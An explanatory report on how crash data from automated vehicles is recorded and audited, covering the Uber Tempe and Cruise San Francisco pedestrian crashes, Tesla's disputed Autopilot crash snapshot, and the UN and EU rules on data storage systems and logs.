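The record of what the car's automated system took in and put out is unusually detailed, but the labels and predicted paths came only from Uber. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which contains the technical findings, lists three members of the group that examined the system: an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving group and a senior adviser at Volvo. Uber supplied a summary of the data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor recordings. The investigators built their timeline from this material. Nothing suggests that Uber altered it, and much of it was damaging to the company. However,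 Volvo's modules stored no labels, so investigators could not have used them to detect a changed label.

**Can someone reproduce the output?** Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of its software from September 2018. According to the company, this version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross and began braking more than four seconds before impact. The recording was evidently complete enough to feed into the software. A replay would have used the version in the car that night and should have produced the same wrong labels, but the NTSB doesn't report one. No outsider ran Uber's test, and the September version included several changes at once, so the result can't show which of them would have saved her.

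The investigation explained why the car failed to brake, but not why the system's label for a woman with a bicycle kept changing. According to Ryan et al., Uber's system used machine learning to detect and classify objects. The published timeline shows the classifier's label at each moment, but not what in the lidar data led it to classify her as a vehicle and then as unknown.

The NTSB report is inconsistent about why the system never labelled her a pedestrian. One passage says this was because she was not at a crossing. Another says the system could identify pedestrians but would not predict that they might jaywalk, and attributes the failure to the difficulty of identifying objects. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* gives the first explanation. The two explanations call for different repairs. An engineer can delete a rule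 that restricts the pedestrian label to crossings, but a classifier that confuses people with vehicles needs better training or better sensors.

The investigators also had no stated standard to check the records against, which is part of a full audit. In 2019 the US road safety regulator had no safety standard for automated driving systems and no procedure for testing them.

### How much the log explained

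*Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes interpretability as the main advantage of modular designs, because engineers can find the module that malfunctioned. The Tempe crash largely supports this. The labels showed that perception was unstable, and the predicted paths showed how this instability caused errors in the next module. The planning entries showed that the car was slowing for a turn and that it identified the danger one second before it responded.

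But the log would have been hard to interpret without Uber's engineers. An outsider might have noticed that the prediction "stationary" usually followed a change of label, and guessed that the software was losing track of the pedestrian, but couldn't have confirmed this without knowing that the software discarded her tracking history by design. The delay before braking was also deliberate, but to someone who didn't know that, it could have looked like a slow computer or a fault in the brakes.

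Investigators' early account of the crash depended heavily on Uber's description of the system's design. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, from May 2018, drew on data from the self-driving system, but it cited Uber for the claims that emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving and that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report instead describes a one-second delay, followed by hard braking if that could still prevent a collision, or an alert if it couldn't. Someone who relied on the first description would have looked for a disabled function and missed the rule that delayed braking.

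Investigators used the log to locate the failure and knowledge of the design to explain it. Modularity helped with both, because people had written the rules connecting the modules and could describe them to investigators. They could also change those rules. Uber's later software kept an object's history when its label changed, treated jaywalking as a possible goal for pedestrians and no longer delayed emergency braking. The learned classifier had no such rules inside it to look up. An audit of a modular system therefore needs both the log and design documents that an outsider can check, much like the requirements and code that aircraft makers must link for certification.

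An end-to-end system might not produce any of the intermediate records that the investigators used. Its log of the same crash might contain only camera images, lidar scans and a planned path that led into Herzberg. Investigators could see that the system had failed to avoid her, but not whether it had not detected her, had classified her as a stationary object or had predicted that she would turn along the lane. To find out, they would have to experiment on the model or try to interpret its internal values.

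Some newer designs keep part of the older structure. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes end-to-end systems that also produce intermediate representations to make the systems easier to interpret. These representations help explain a crash only if the planned path depends on them. In Uber's car, the label mattered because the prediction module used it. If a model produces a label only as a by-product, the label could be correct while the car drives on for some other reason.

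Since 2018, developers have moved towards larger learned models that handle more of the driving. According to *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), end-to-end models are approaching real-world use, but their lack of interpretability still makes their errors hard to analyze.

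## Cruise and Tesla: crash records held by the company under investigation

Uber gave the NTSB data that damaged its own case, but investigators can't count on every company to do that. After crashes involving a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco and a Tesla in Florida, each company had its vehicle's recording of the crash within hours, and the disputes were about who else got to see it.

### What the Cruise car did

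Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing 5th Street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

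Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause and a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) released both reports in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. According to Exponent, the car had tracked the woman and the Nissan correctly and predicted a path for each, but its planning software didn't account for a possible collision between them. She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her, the last moment at which braking could have avoided the impact. The car sent its first braking command about half a second later and was still travelling at 18.6 miles an hour when it hit her. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too.

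However, an attentive human driver would not have driven on. Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision partly based on where on the car the impact occurred, which it worked out from the object's last tracked position. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used for this detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the impact as a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the car was supposed to pull over in the outermost lane.

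The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software did not classify its position as a stopping place. The car set off again 1.83 seconds after the impact and reached 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped only because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly said the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, since the cars were programmed to drive up to 100 feet or a full block to find a safe place to stop.

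The data thus showed what happened, the car's inputs and outputs, and much of the reason for its behavior. As in Tempe, the perception software did not label the pedestrian consistently. This did not affect what the car did after the impact, because the rule treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a pedestrian. Cruise told regulators that updated software would have kept the car stationary, but the public version of Exponent's report doesn't describe anyone replaying the original software to reproduce its output.

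Exponent also relied on data supplied by Cruise and viewed it in Cruise's own visualisation tool. Its engineers wrote that they could not guarantee that the material was accurate or complete. The software version and most of the detailed analysis of what the car did after the impact are blacked out in the public copy of the report, so outsiders can't check Exponent's conclusions.

### What Cruise knew and what it disclosed

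Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the Cruise car dragged her. Early news reports blamed the Cruise car alone, and executives focused on correcting them. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer working from data sent to the company's remote assistance centre told colleagues in a chat channel that the car appeared to have moved with the woman underneath.

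The complete 45-second video from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify employees until 6:28 a.m., after it had processed all the other data from the car. By then, a crisis meeting had started, in which more than 100 participants discussed the dragging. Later that morning, six employees met to prepare for a briefing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. According to notes from their meeting, a senior company lawyer considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly".

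None of the employees who briefed regulators that day brought it up. They planned to play the complete video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. Quinn Emanuel reconstructed what each audience received on 3 October:

| Audience | What Cruise presented | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | The complete video, over a failing internet connection | Officials did not see all of it; Cruise sent the file at 1:40 p.m. |
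| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), 11:30 a.m. | Disputed | Officials left unaware of the dragging |
| Public Utilities Commission, about 12:30 p.m. | A phone call that left out the dragging | Cruise sent the video on 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | The complete video, without technical problems | Officials saw the car move again and asked about it |
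| Reporters, into the afternoon | A clip ending at the impact, and a statement that the car had stopped immediately | *Forbes* reported the dragging on 6 October |

The city officials' meeting suggests that an uninterrupted video could have informed the other agencies. But the officials watched it up to half a dozen times. Two of the four Cruise employees there had never seen it before, and one described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning".

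Cruise had a nine-camera recording of the crash but no reliable record of what it had shown the DMV, which issues permits for driverless cars in California. The DMV insists that the footage it saw ended at the car's first stop. All but one of the Cruise employees who attended the meeting said they had shown the complete video, though some could not say whether the dragging had been visible. Cruise's security staff examined the presenter's computer and found that he had the complete video and had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but they could not establish which version he had played.

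Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. NHTSA required Cruise to report the crash within a day and to describe "the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. Company policy required approval from the lawyer whose view of the "biggest issue" appears in the meeting notes, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. The paralegal repeated the account in the ten-day report and wrote that there were no updates. Cruise disclosed the dragging in its third report, on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

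### The penalties and the question of intent

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled the software in 950 cars. Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

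In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty under a consent order with NHTSA. By then, Cruise had found four crash reports that needed more detail about what its driving system had done. The order also required Cruise to submit a plan for improving its reporting and to meet with the regulator quarterly for at least two years, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. Two months later, the company agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, Claims Journal (2024) reported. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

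It is harder to judge whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. The best evidence for this view is that Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video the day after the crash and showed it to city officials that same afternoon, which would make little sense if it planned to hide the dragging. But two interviewees said colleagues were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging, and Cruise kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately even though its communications staff knew otherwise.

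Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but it did not interview the regulators. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's.

Ten months after the law firm's report, prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission covers only the record given to NHTSA, so it doesn't settle what happened in the video briefings. But it is hard to reconcile with the law firm's broader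 conclusion, and it shows the risk of relying on an investigation commissioned by the company being investigated.

### Tesla and the missing crash data

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to supervise it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee told police at the scene that he had dropped his phone and looked down, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025).

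According to Jacobs's *Hacker's intervention exposes Tesla crash records, shifts legal precedent*, the most important record was a "collision snapshot" from the car's Autopilot computer, with data from before and after the crash. The car sent the snapshot to Tesla's servers within moments and then marked its own copy for deletion. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* reports that this was standard practice for Autopilot computers at the time. Anyone who wanted the snapshot would therefore normally have to get it from Tesla.

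Police took the car's Autopilot computer and infotainment system to a Tesla technician for diagnosis, but the car's copy of the crash data was considered unrecoverable at the time, according to aggregoctt's *Tesla denied having fatal crash data until a hacker found it*, a reposted news article. When Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued, Tesla said it could not find the data.

Their lawyers turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart and copying their data. Working from a forensic copy of the computer's contents, he found the data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025). The data could be recovered because a file marked for deletion usually stays in memory until the computer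 needs the space. Using a copy also avoided switching on the original computer, which might have changed its contents or connected to Tesla's servers.

Tesla later admitted in court that it still had a copy. Its lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and denied that it was deliberate, PC Gamer reports. The reposted article, which also draws on the *Washington Post*, gives a less favorable account, in which someone at Tesla probably took "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. Both accounts could be true if another copy survived elsewhere in the company. Either way, the plaintiffs could not get the record by asking Tesla for it.

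The plaintiffs' lawyers expected the data to expose Autopilot's shortcomings. Their lawsuit alleged that the car had failed to alert McGee to the couple ahead, according to The Spokesman-Review. Tesla blamed McGee, saying that he had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed, and that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee's statement to the police supports part of this account.

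In August 2025 the jury put most of the blame on McGee but assigned Tesla 33% of the fault, ordering the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Before this trial, Tesla had not faced a significant finding of liability over Autopilot in a litigated case, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The verdict does not show how much the dispute over the data influenced the jury.

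In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to overturn the verdict against Tesla or cut the punitive damages to about $129 million, three times the compensation. They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court failed to apply a limit in Florida law, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report.

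Crash records can also help a manufacturer. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* covers a crash in Texas in which a Tesla Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, a finding that is more credible from the NTSB than it would be from Tesla. Cruise's 14-second video was good evidence that the Nissan had hit the pedestrian first, but regulators had less reason to trust the rest of Cruise's account after it left out that its car had dragged her.

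### What US crash-reporting rules secure

A crash record is useful for an audit only if people outside the company can obtain and read it, it covers the whole event, and the company has to hand it over even if nobody asks the right question. Cruise filed its three reports under the main US rule on crash reporting, NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The order requires manufacturers and operators of self-driving vehicles, and of vehicles with "Level 2" driver assistance such as Autopilot, to report crashes that meet certain criteria. In 2023, for instance, Cruise had to report any crash that caused injury or property damage if its driving system had been in use within the 30 seconds before the crash.

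The order does the most to ensure disclosure. A company has to report a crash even if no official asks about it, and the Cruise case shows that NHTSA will punish an incomplete report. But the fines were small for a subsidiary of GM, and the suspension of Cruise's permits under California's rules did far more damage to its business. NHTSA can also demand further information. It asked Cruise for the video the morning after the crash and received it that afternoon.

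The public gets less than the regulator. Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), a law firm's guide, lists three parts of a report that a company could ask NHTSA to keep confidential:

- the version of the driving system
- whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for
- the narrative of the crash

An outside auditor would need the software version to know which software to replay, the designed conditions to check the car's behaviour against, and the narrative to learn whether the car moved again after an impact. Tesla has used the option to withhold narratives for its robotaxi crashes in Austin.

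The completeness of crash reports depends largely on what the company itself discloses. NHTSA found that some companies had reported driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, and the reverse. In October 2023 it opened an investigation into how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians, citing four incidents, two of which had come to light only through social media. NHTSA amended its crash-reporting order for the third time in April 2025, with effect from June. It says the changes reduce the burden on companies and focus the reports on information critical to safety. Companies once had one day to report the most serious crashes and now have five.

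A report about the car may also leave out what company staff saw. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise's remote assistance staff received live data from the car, but Quinn Emanuel's investigation could not establish exactly what they saw that evening. According to notes from an internal interview, one of them had seen the woman "flung onto hood" and another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two staff members only after Cruise's layoffs. One declined an interview and the other did not respond.

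A bigger gap is that the order requires companies to report a crash but leaves the underlying log with them. If the Key Largo crash had happened after 2021, Tesla would have had to report it to NHTSA, but the police and the victims' families would still have depended on the company for the snapshot. Courts can order companies to produce evidence in the US and, under newer liability rules, in the EU, but a court order is of little use if the company says it cannot find the file. A tamper-evident log would show that data had been deleted but would not recover it. If a second copy had been kept in the car or by an independent body, the plaintiffs would not have needed Tesla's.

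Even with a copy of the vehicle's data, investigators would still have needed someone who could read it. The Standing General Order standardises the form on which companies describe a crash, but not the format of the vehicle's data. Exponent needed Cruise's software and frequent help from its engineers to interpret the San Francisco recording. In the Florida case, the plaintiffs had a complete copy of the computer's memory but could not find the crash data in it until they hired a hacker who already knew how Tesla stored its files.

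## The UN rules on data recording in self-driving vehicles

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. Every such vehicle must carry a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), which records what the automated system did and what happened around a crash. The rules list the data a manufacturer must record and require a way of reading it that follows a public standard. The victims' lawyers in the Key Largo case had no such way of reading the data. The record may still be stored on the manufacturer's own servers.

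The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, usually called WP.29, approved two texts with much the same technical content because its members belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale and other members recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries like the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. No. 185 covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects and summarises UN vehicle documents. Both texts rely less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) and its reports on vehicles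 in use.

### What is in force

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would probably enter into force in about a month. Regulation No. 185 will take longer because of the treaty procedure. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of the draft, giving them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A country that objects, or gives notice that it won't apply the regulation from that date, is not bound by it.

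GTR No. 26 does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start that process for all or part of the text. A party that concludes it cannot adopt the text must explain why to WP.29 in writing.

### The two earlier recorders

Most new cars already have an event data recorder (EDR). UN Regulation No. 160 specifies what it stores in cars and vans, including speed, braking, accelerator position, seat belts and airbags. The recorder normally saves its data when the car's speed changes by more than 8 kilometres an hour within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag fires. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, the regulation leaves out the location, the driver's identity, and the date and time of the crash to protect privacy.

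A crash with a pedestrian can easily change a car's speed by too little to reach the recording threshold. If a 2,000-kilogram car hits a 70-kilogram person at 30 kilometres an hour and the two move on together, the car slows by only about 1 kilometre an hour. The original device was designed to record violent impacts between heavy objects, but newer versions of the regulation add triggers for pedestrians and cyclists.

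An EDR also cannot show whether a person or the software was driving. This became a practical problem when manufacturers began to sell cars that drive themselves for part of a trip. In 2019, governments and industry set up a working group on EDRs and a new kind of recorder. According to Doherty (2021), the new recorder is meant to store enough data to establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the automated system and the driver.

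UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, introduced the first data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). A car with automated lane keeping steers and brakes by itself on a motorway, and the driver has to take over when asked. The recorder stores what IEEE's *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2023) calls "timestamped flags", entries that each record an event with its date and its time to the second. These events are switching the system on and off, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and severe failures. An investigator must also be able to tell which software version was running. The memory has to hold 2,500 entries, about six months of use.

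Suppose the entries show that the system asked the driver to take over at 8:31:40, that it switched off at 8:31:47 because the driver was steering, and that the crash came two seconds later. A court could see who was in control at impact and ask whether two seconds were enough for the driver to understand the traffic. But the entries would not show whether the system had detected the car ahead.

| | EDR, No. 160 | DSSAD, No. 157 | DSSAD, No. 185 |
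|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a recording | A crash | A change in the state of the system | A change in the state of the system, or a trigger such as a collision |
| What it stores | Movement, driver inputs, belts and airbags | Flags | Flags, vehicle movement and sensor information |
| Date and time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Camera images | No | No | 7 seconds before and after the trigger |

### What the new recorder has to store

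In June 2025, WP.29 endorsed guidance on the recorder, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). The working group then moved the guidance into the new rules as Annex 8 of No. 185 and Annex 6 of the GTR, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*.

The first part of the data resembles the flags of No. 157. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists the activation and deactivation of a driving feature, departures from the conditions the feature was designed for, and fallback responses, such as pulling over and stopping when the system can't continue. The second part, which is new, is a time series (repeated measurements over a period) of the vehicle's movement and of information from its sensors. The recorder must keep this time series when a trigger such as a collision occurs.

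Camera images belong to the second part. The draft that went to WP.29 in March 2026 did not specify whether they were mandatory, because that entry was left blank. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a correction in April filled in "Mandatory" and set the window at 7 seconds either side of the trigger. The final text in June included this change.

Fourteen seconds of images would have covered much of the two pedestrian crashes described earlier. Uber's car first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, so the images would have started before the detection. The Cruise car in San Francisco set off again 1.83 seconds after the impact and drove about 6 metres, reaching 7.7 miles an hour. If its average speed was half of that, it stopped a little over five seconds after the impact, within the period the images would have covered. A regulator with those images would not have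 had to rely on Cruise to disclose the dragging.

It is less clear how much investigators will be able to see in the images. *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo, 2026), a talk given at a Stuttgart conference in June 2026, addressed the necessary resolution, which was still under debate. The vehicle combines high-resolution data from several kinds of sensor, but the recorder is expected to keep mainly camera images, partly because of the volume of data. An investigator could probably use a reduced image to check whether a pedestrian was visible, but couldn't feed it back into the driving software and expect the same output, especially if the software had also used lidar. With the new DSSAD, investigators can therefore give much better answers to the first two audit questions, what happened and what the machine took in and put out, but the recorder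 isn't designed for replay.

### Reading and protecting the data

The manufacturer may store the data in the vehicle or elsewhere, but the data must be "readily available" and retrievable through an electronic interface that complies with a publicly available standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Within the limits of data protection law, someone using the vehicle must be able to see on its display when a feature was switched on or off. A driver accused of causing a crash could then check whether the feature was on at the time without asking the manufacturer.

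A record stored outside the vehicle survives if the vehicle burns. The working group discussed fire-resistant storage in February 2026 but reached no agreement, although flight recorders have had it for decades. It did agree on the wording for what happens when power or communication fails. The drawback of storing records outside the vehicle, as in the Key Largo case, is that the company may say it can't find the file, and a public standard for the interface doesn't help with that.

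Under No. 157, manufacturers must also protect stored data against changes such as deletion, for example through a tamper-resistant design. The guidance that became the annexes covers security too. This protection is weaker than a tamper-evident log, especially when the company that built it is the one most likely to have tampered with the data.

An audit needs a stated standard as well as data. A UK paper from September 2026 lists places in No. 185 where a requirement has no matching assessment provision, and others where the authority has to assess something that no requirement mentions. The GlobalAutoRegs summary of the paper doesn't single out the recorder, but an authority would have trouble refusing approval under a requirement if it had no agreed way to check compliance.

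### How the experts chose the data

The working group disagreed for years about what the recorder was for. By about 2022, after 56 meetings, some experts still wanted to record only how the system performed, while others also wanted data for reconstructing crashes and deciding who was liable, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. The recorder's purpose affects which data it has to store. A court needs a handful of flags to decide whether the driver or the system was in control, while an engineer investigating why the system failed to brake needs to know what it had detected.

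*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, describes what each group of data can be used for. Flags for fallback responses show whether the system followed the correct procedure, and records of the lights, signals and braking it ordered show how it dealt with other road users. A fuller record would also include the objects the system perceived and the actions it requested. It is harder to decide whether the record should also include the planning module's output.

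Suppose the recorder does not log the car's planning. A self-driving car travelling at 70 miles an hour (31 metres a second) on an unlit motorway at night hits a broken-down van with no lights. Ten seconds of data cover the last 310 metres before the van, seven seconds cover 220 and five seconds cover 155. If the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 80 metres to stop, so all three recordings include the point where it should have started braking. Only the ten-second recording is likely to show the van coming into sensor range.

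The investigator now compares the list of perceived objects with the requested actions:

- If the van never appears among the objects, perception failed. The images may show whether a careful driver could have seen it.
- If the van appears 150 metres ahead and the car requests full braking at once but hardly slows down, the brakes failed.
- If the van appears 150 metres ahead and the car requests braking only at 40 metres, the fault lies somewhere between perception and action.

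In the last case, a record of only objects and requested actions shows the investigator where to look but not what went wrong. The software may have predicted that the van would move off, treated it as a sign above the road, or delayed braking by design, as Uber's software did in Tempe.

There is still a reasonable argument for leaving planning out. Every manufacturer represents plans differently, and an end-to-end system may have no separate plan to record. A rule that applies to all designs can more easily require records of inputs and outputs. However, this minimum does not answer the fourth audit question, why the machine produced its output, even for modular systems, where recorded plans could answer part of it.

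### Near misses, detected objects and sampling rates

The main disagreement in late 2025 was over recording near misses. The European Commission proposed that the recorder save data whenever the time to collision fell below a threshold, even if the car then braked in time. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the vehicle is approaching it, so a car 20 metres behind a truck and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of two seconds. Two industry associations, OICA for vehicle manufacturers and CLEPA for their suppliers, responded with a position paper and their own amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs lists.

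One argument for the trigger is that near misses are far more common than crashes, but they are difficult to define. In October 2026 the Commission presented tests of measures of danger on data from everyday driving by American volunteers, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Time to collision scored 0.832 for distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883. A score of 0.832 means that the measure ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 83% of the time. That is useful for comparing fleets of vehicles but rather weak for a trigger, because a vehicle spends nearly all its time driving normally, and even a low rate of false alarms would fill the memory with uneventful braking.

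According to GlobalAutoRegs, by March 2026 the group had postponed near misses to a second phase, saying it first had to clarify the concept and its contribution to safety. Manufacturers still have to monitor their vehicles on the road and report certain dangerous occurrences. But they choose and interpret the underlying data, so their reports are a poor substitute for a recording that starts automatically.

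In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), the industry associations OICA and CLEPA argued that the existing triggers for trucks and other heavy vehicles, such as sudden deceleration or the vehicle's last stop, are unreliable signs of a collision. Sudden deceleration occurs so often that a recorder couldn't keep the time series for several months. The associations preferred to rely on a detected collision, combined with either the airbag system or a new independent trigger. Their objection is sensible, but a trigger that depends on the driving software to detect collisions will miss any that the software doesn't detect.

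Governments and industry also proposed competing texts on "detected objects" in January and February 2026, and the group approved a definition in February. The wording matters because a perception module may track dozens of objects at once, drop some after a fraction of a second and change the labels of others. A recorder that kept only objects with a stable label might have recorded little about Elaine Herzberg, whom the system classified at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and unknown. An object list also omits anything the system failed to detect, which is the best reason for making images compulsory.

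The argument over sampling rates mostly concerned the EDR. In March 2026 the group chose 10 readings a second over 2. Regulators wanted the extra readings for reconstructing accidents, while industry had objected to the burden of implementing the change. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 14 metres between readings at the lower rate and less than 3 metres at the higher one. A proposal on GlobalAutoRegs makes the same case for yaw rate, the speed at which a car turns about its vertical axis. At the lower rate, a half-second swerve may leave a single reading, which can't show whether the car turned only one way or then turned back the other way.

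The length of the recording also matters. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) notes that the automated system could be the only witness to a collision, so there may be no other evidence of anything outside the recording. A paper that the UK's transport department submitted in May 2026 suggests that a few seconds can be too short. It describes a collision, investigated by the NTSB, before which the car alerted its driver in three stages, the first lasting 5 seconds and the second 8. A recorder that kept only the last 5 or even 7 seconds would have missed the whole first alert.

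### The United States and China

The United States supported the GTR but has not made a DSSAD compulsory. In January 2026, NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft, including on whether it conflicts with existing US standards and how it might affect innovation. On 31 July, the agency opened a docket on updating its voluntary guidance for automated driving, with a possible chapter on data capture, reporting and governance. The comment period runs until July 2027, so even non-binding advice on recorders is some way off. The federal Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes but does not specify how to record them.

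US rules require EDRs to record a longer period before a crash than the UN's do. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders*, a final rule that took effect in January 2025, extends this period from 5 seconds at 2 readings a second to 20 seconds at 10. The rule set September 2027 as the compliance date for most manufacturers. It applies only to vehicles that have an EDR and does not oblige manufacturers to fit one, though nearly all do. The NTSB, which investigates crashes, objected in *Response NHTSA NPRM Event Data Recorders* that the proposal was not enough for a full understanding of crashes involving driver assistance. For example, speed and braking data would show that a Tesla didn't slow down for a stop sign, but not whether Autopilot had recognised the sign.

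California goes further than the federal government. Its Vehicle Code requires self-driving vehicles to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision in a read-only format, and the data must be kept for three years. The 30-second minimum is more than four times as long as the UN's window for images before an event, but California's law does not set a common format.

China has a compulsory national standard for these recorders, GB 44497-2024, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to vehicles that can do all the driving, at least under some conditions. China's representative at the UN talks said in January that the country's wider regulation on automated driving was based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions. A manufacturer that sells in several markets may therefore build its recorder to meet the most demanding national rule.

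### Japan's and the Netherlands' proposals for learned systems

The new rules are meant to be technology-neutral, which leaves open how well they suit an end-to-end system, in which one learned model does all the driving. Japan raised this in a paper of 2 October 2026. It acknowledged that end-to-end systems can respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on expensive high-definition maps. But it was concerned that it is hard to see how such a system makes decisions, to reproduce its behaviour, and to find the root cause of an accident. These concerns correspond closely to the third and fourth audit questions. Japan proposed that the experts first identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the text.

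If the car on the night motorway had used an end-to-end driving system, the recorder might have contained images of the van and a late braking request but no list of objects, so the investigator could not even have ruled out a failure to detect the van. Seven seconds of camera images are also far too little for a replay.

A new working group is taking over responsibility for the DSSAD, and its list of topics includes end-to-end systems. It is due to meet for the first time in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. It has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments, and developers will probably have put several more generations of models on the road by then.

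Later in October, the Netherlands suggested regulating the company's procedures instead of testing the AI. Under its proposed AI management system, a manufacturer would have to show that it controls its training data, model development, testing, changes to the model and monitoring on the road. This system would be used alongside the management systems that UN rules already require for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The approach would avoid both special test procedures for AI and a new approval for each model update.

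Such a system could help with replay, because a company that controls changes properly knows which model was in each car on a given day and can still run it. It would also make the recorder more important. If a manufacturer can update a model without a new approval, a car may crash while running a version that no authority has examined, and an investigator would need the recorder to identify that version.

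## The EU rules on logs for machinery and high-risk AI

The European Union treats a warehouse robot as machinery. The UN vehicle rules don't cover it because it doesn't drive on public roads. From 20 January 2027, anyone who sells one in the EU has to comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a general safety law for machines known as the Machinery Regulation. It contains two logging requirements that matter for robots.

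The AI Act of 2024 separately requires logs from "high-risk" AI systems, but in July 2026 lawmakers exempted machinery from most of the Act. A third law, the new Product Liability Directive, governs what an injured worker can obtain in court.

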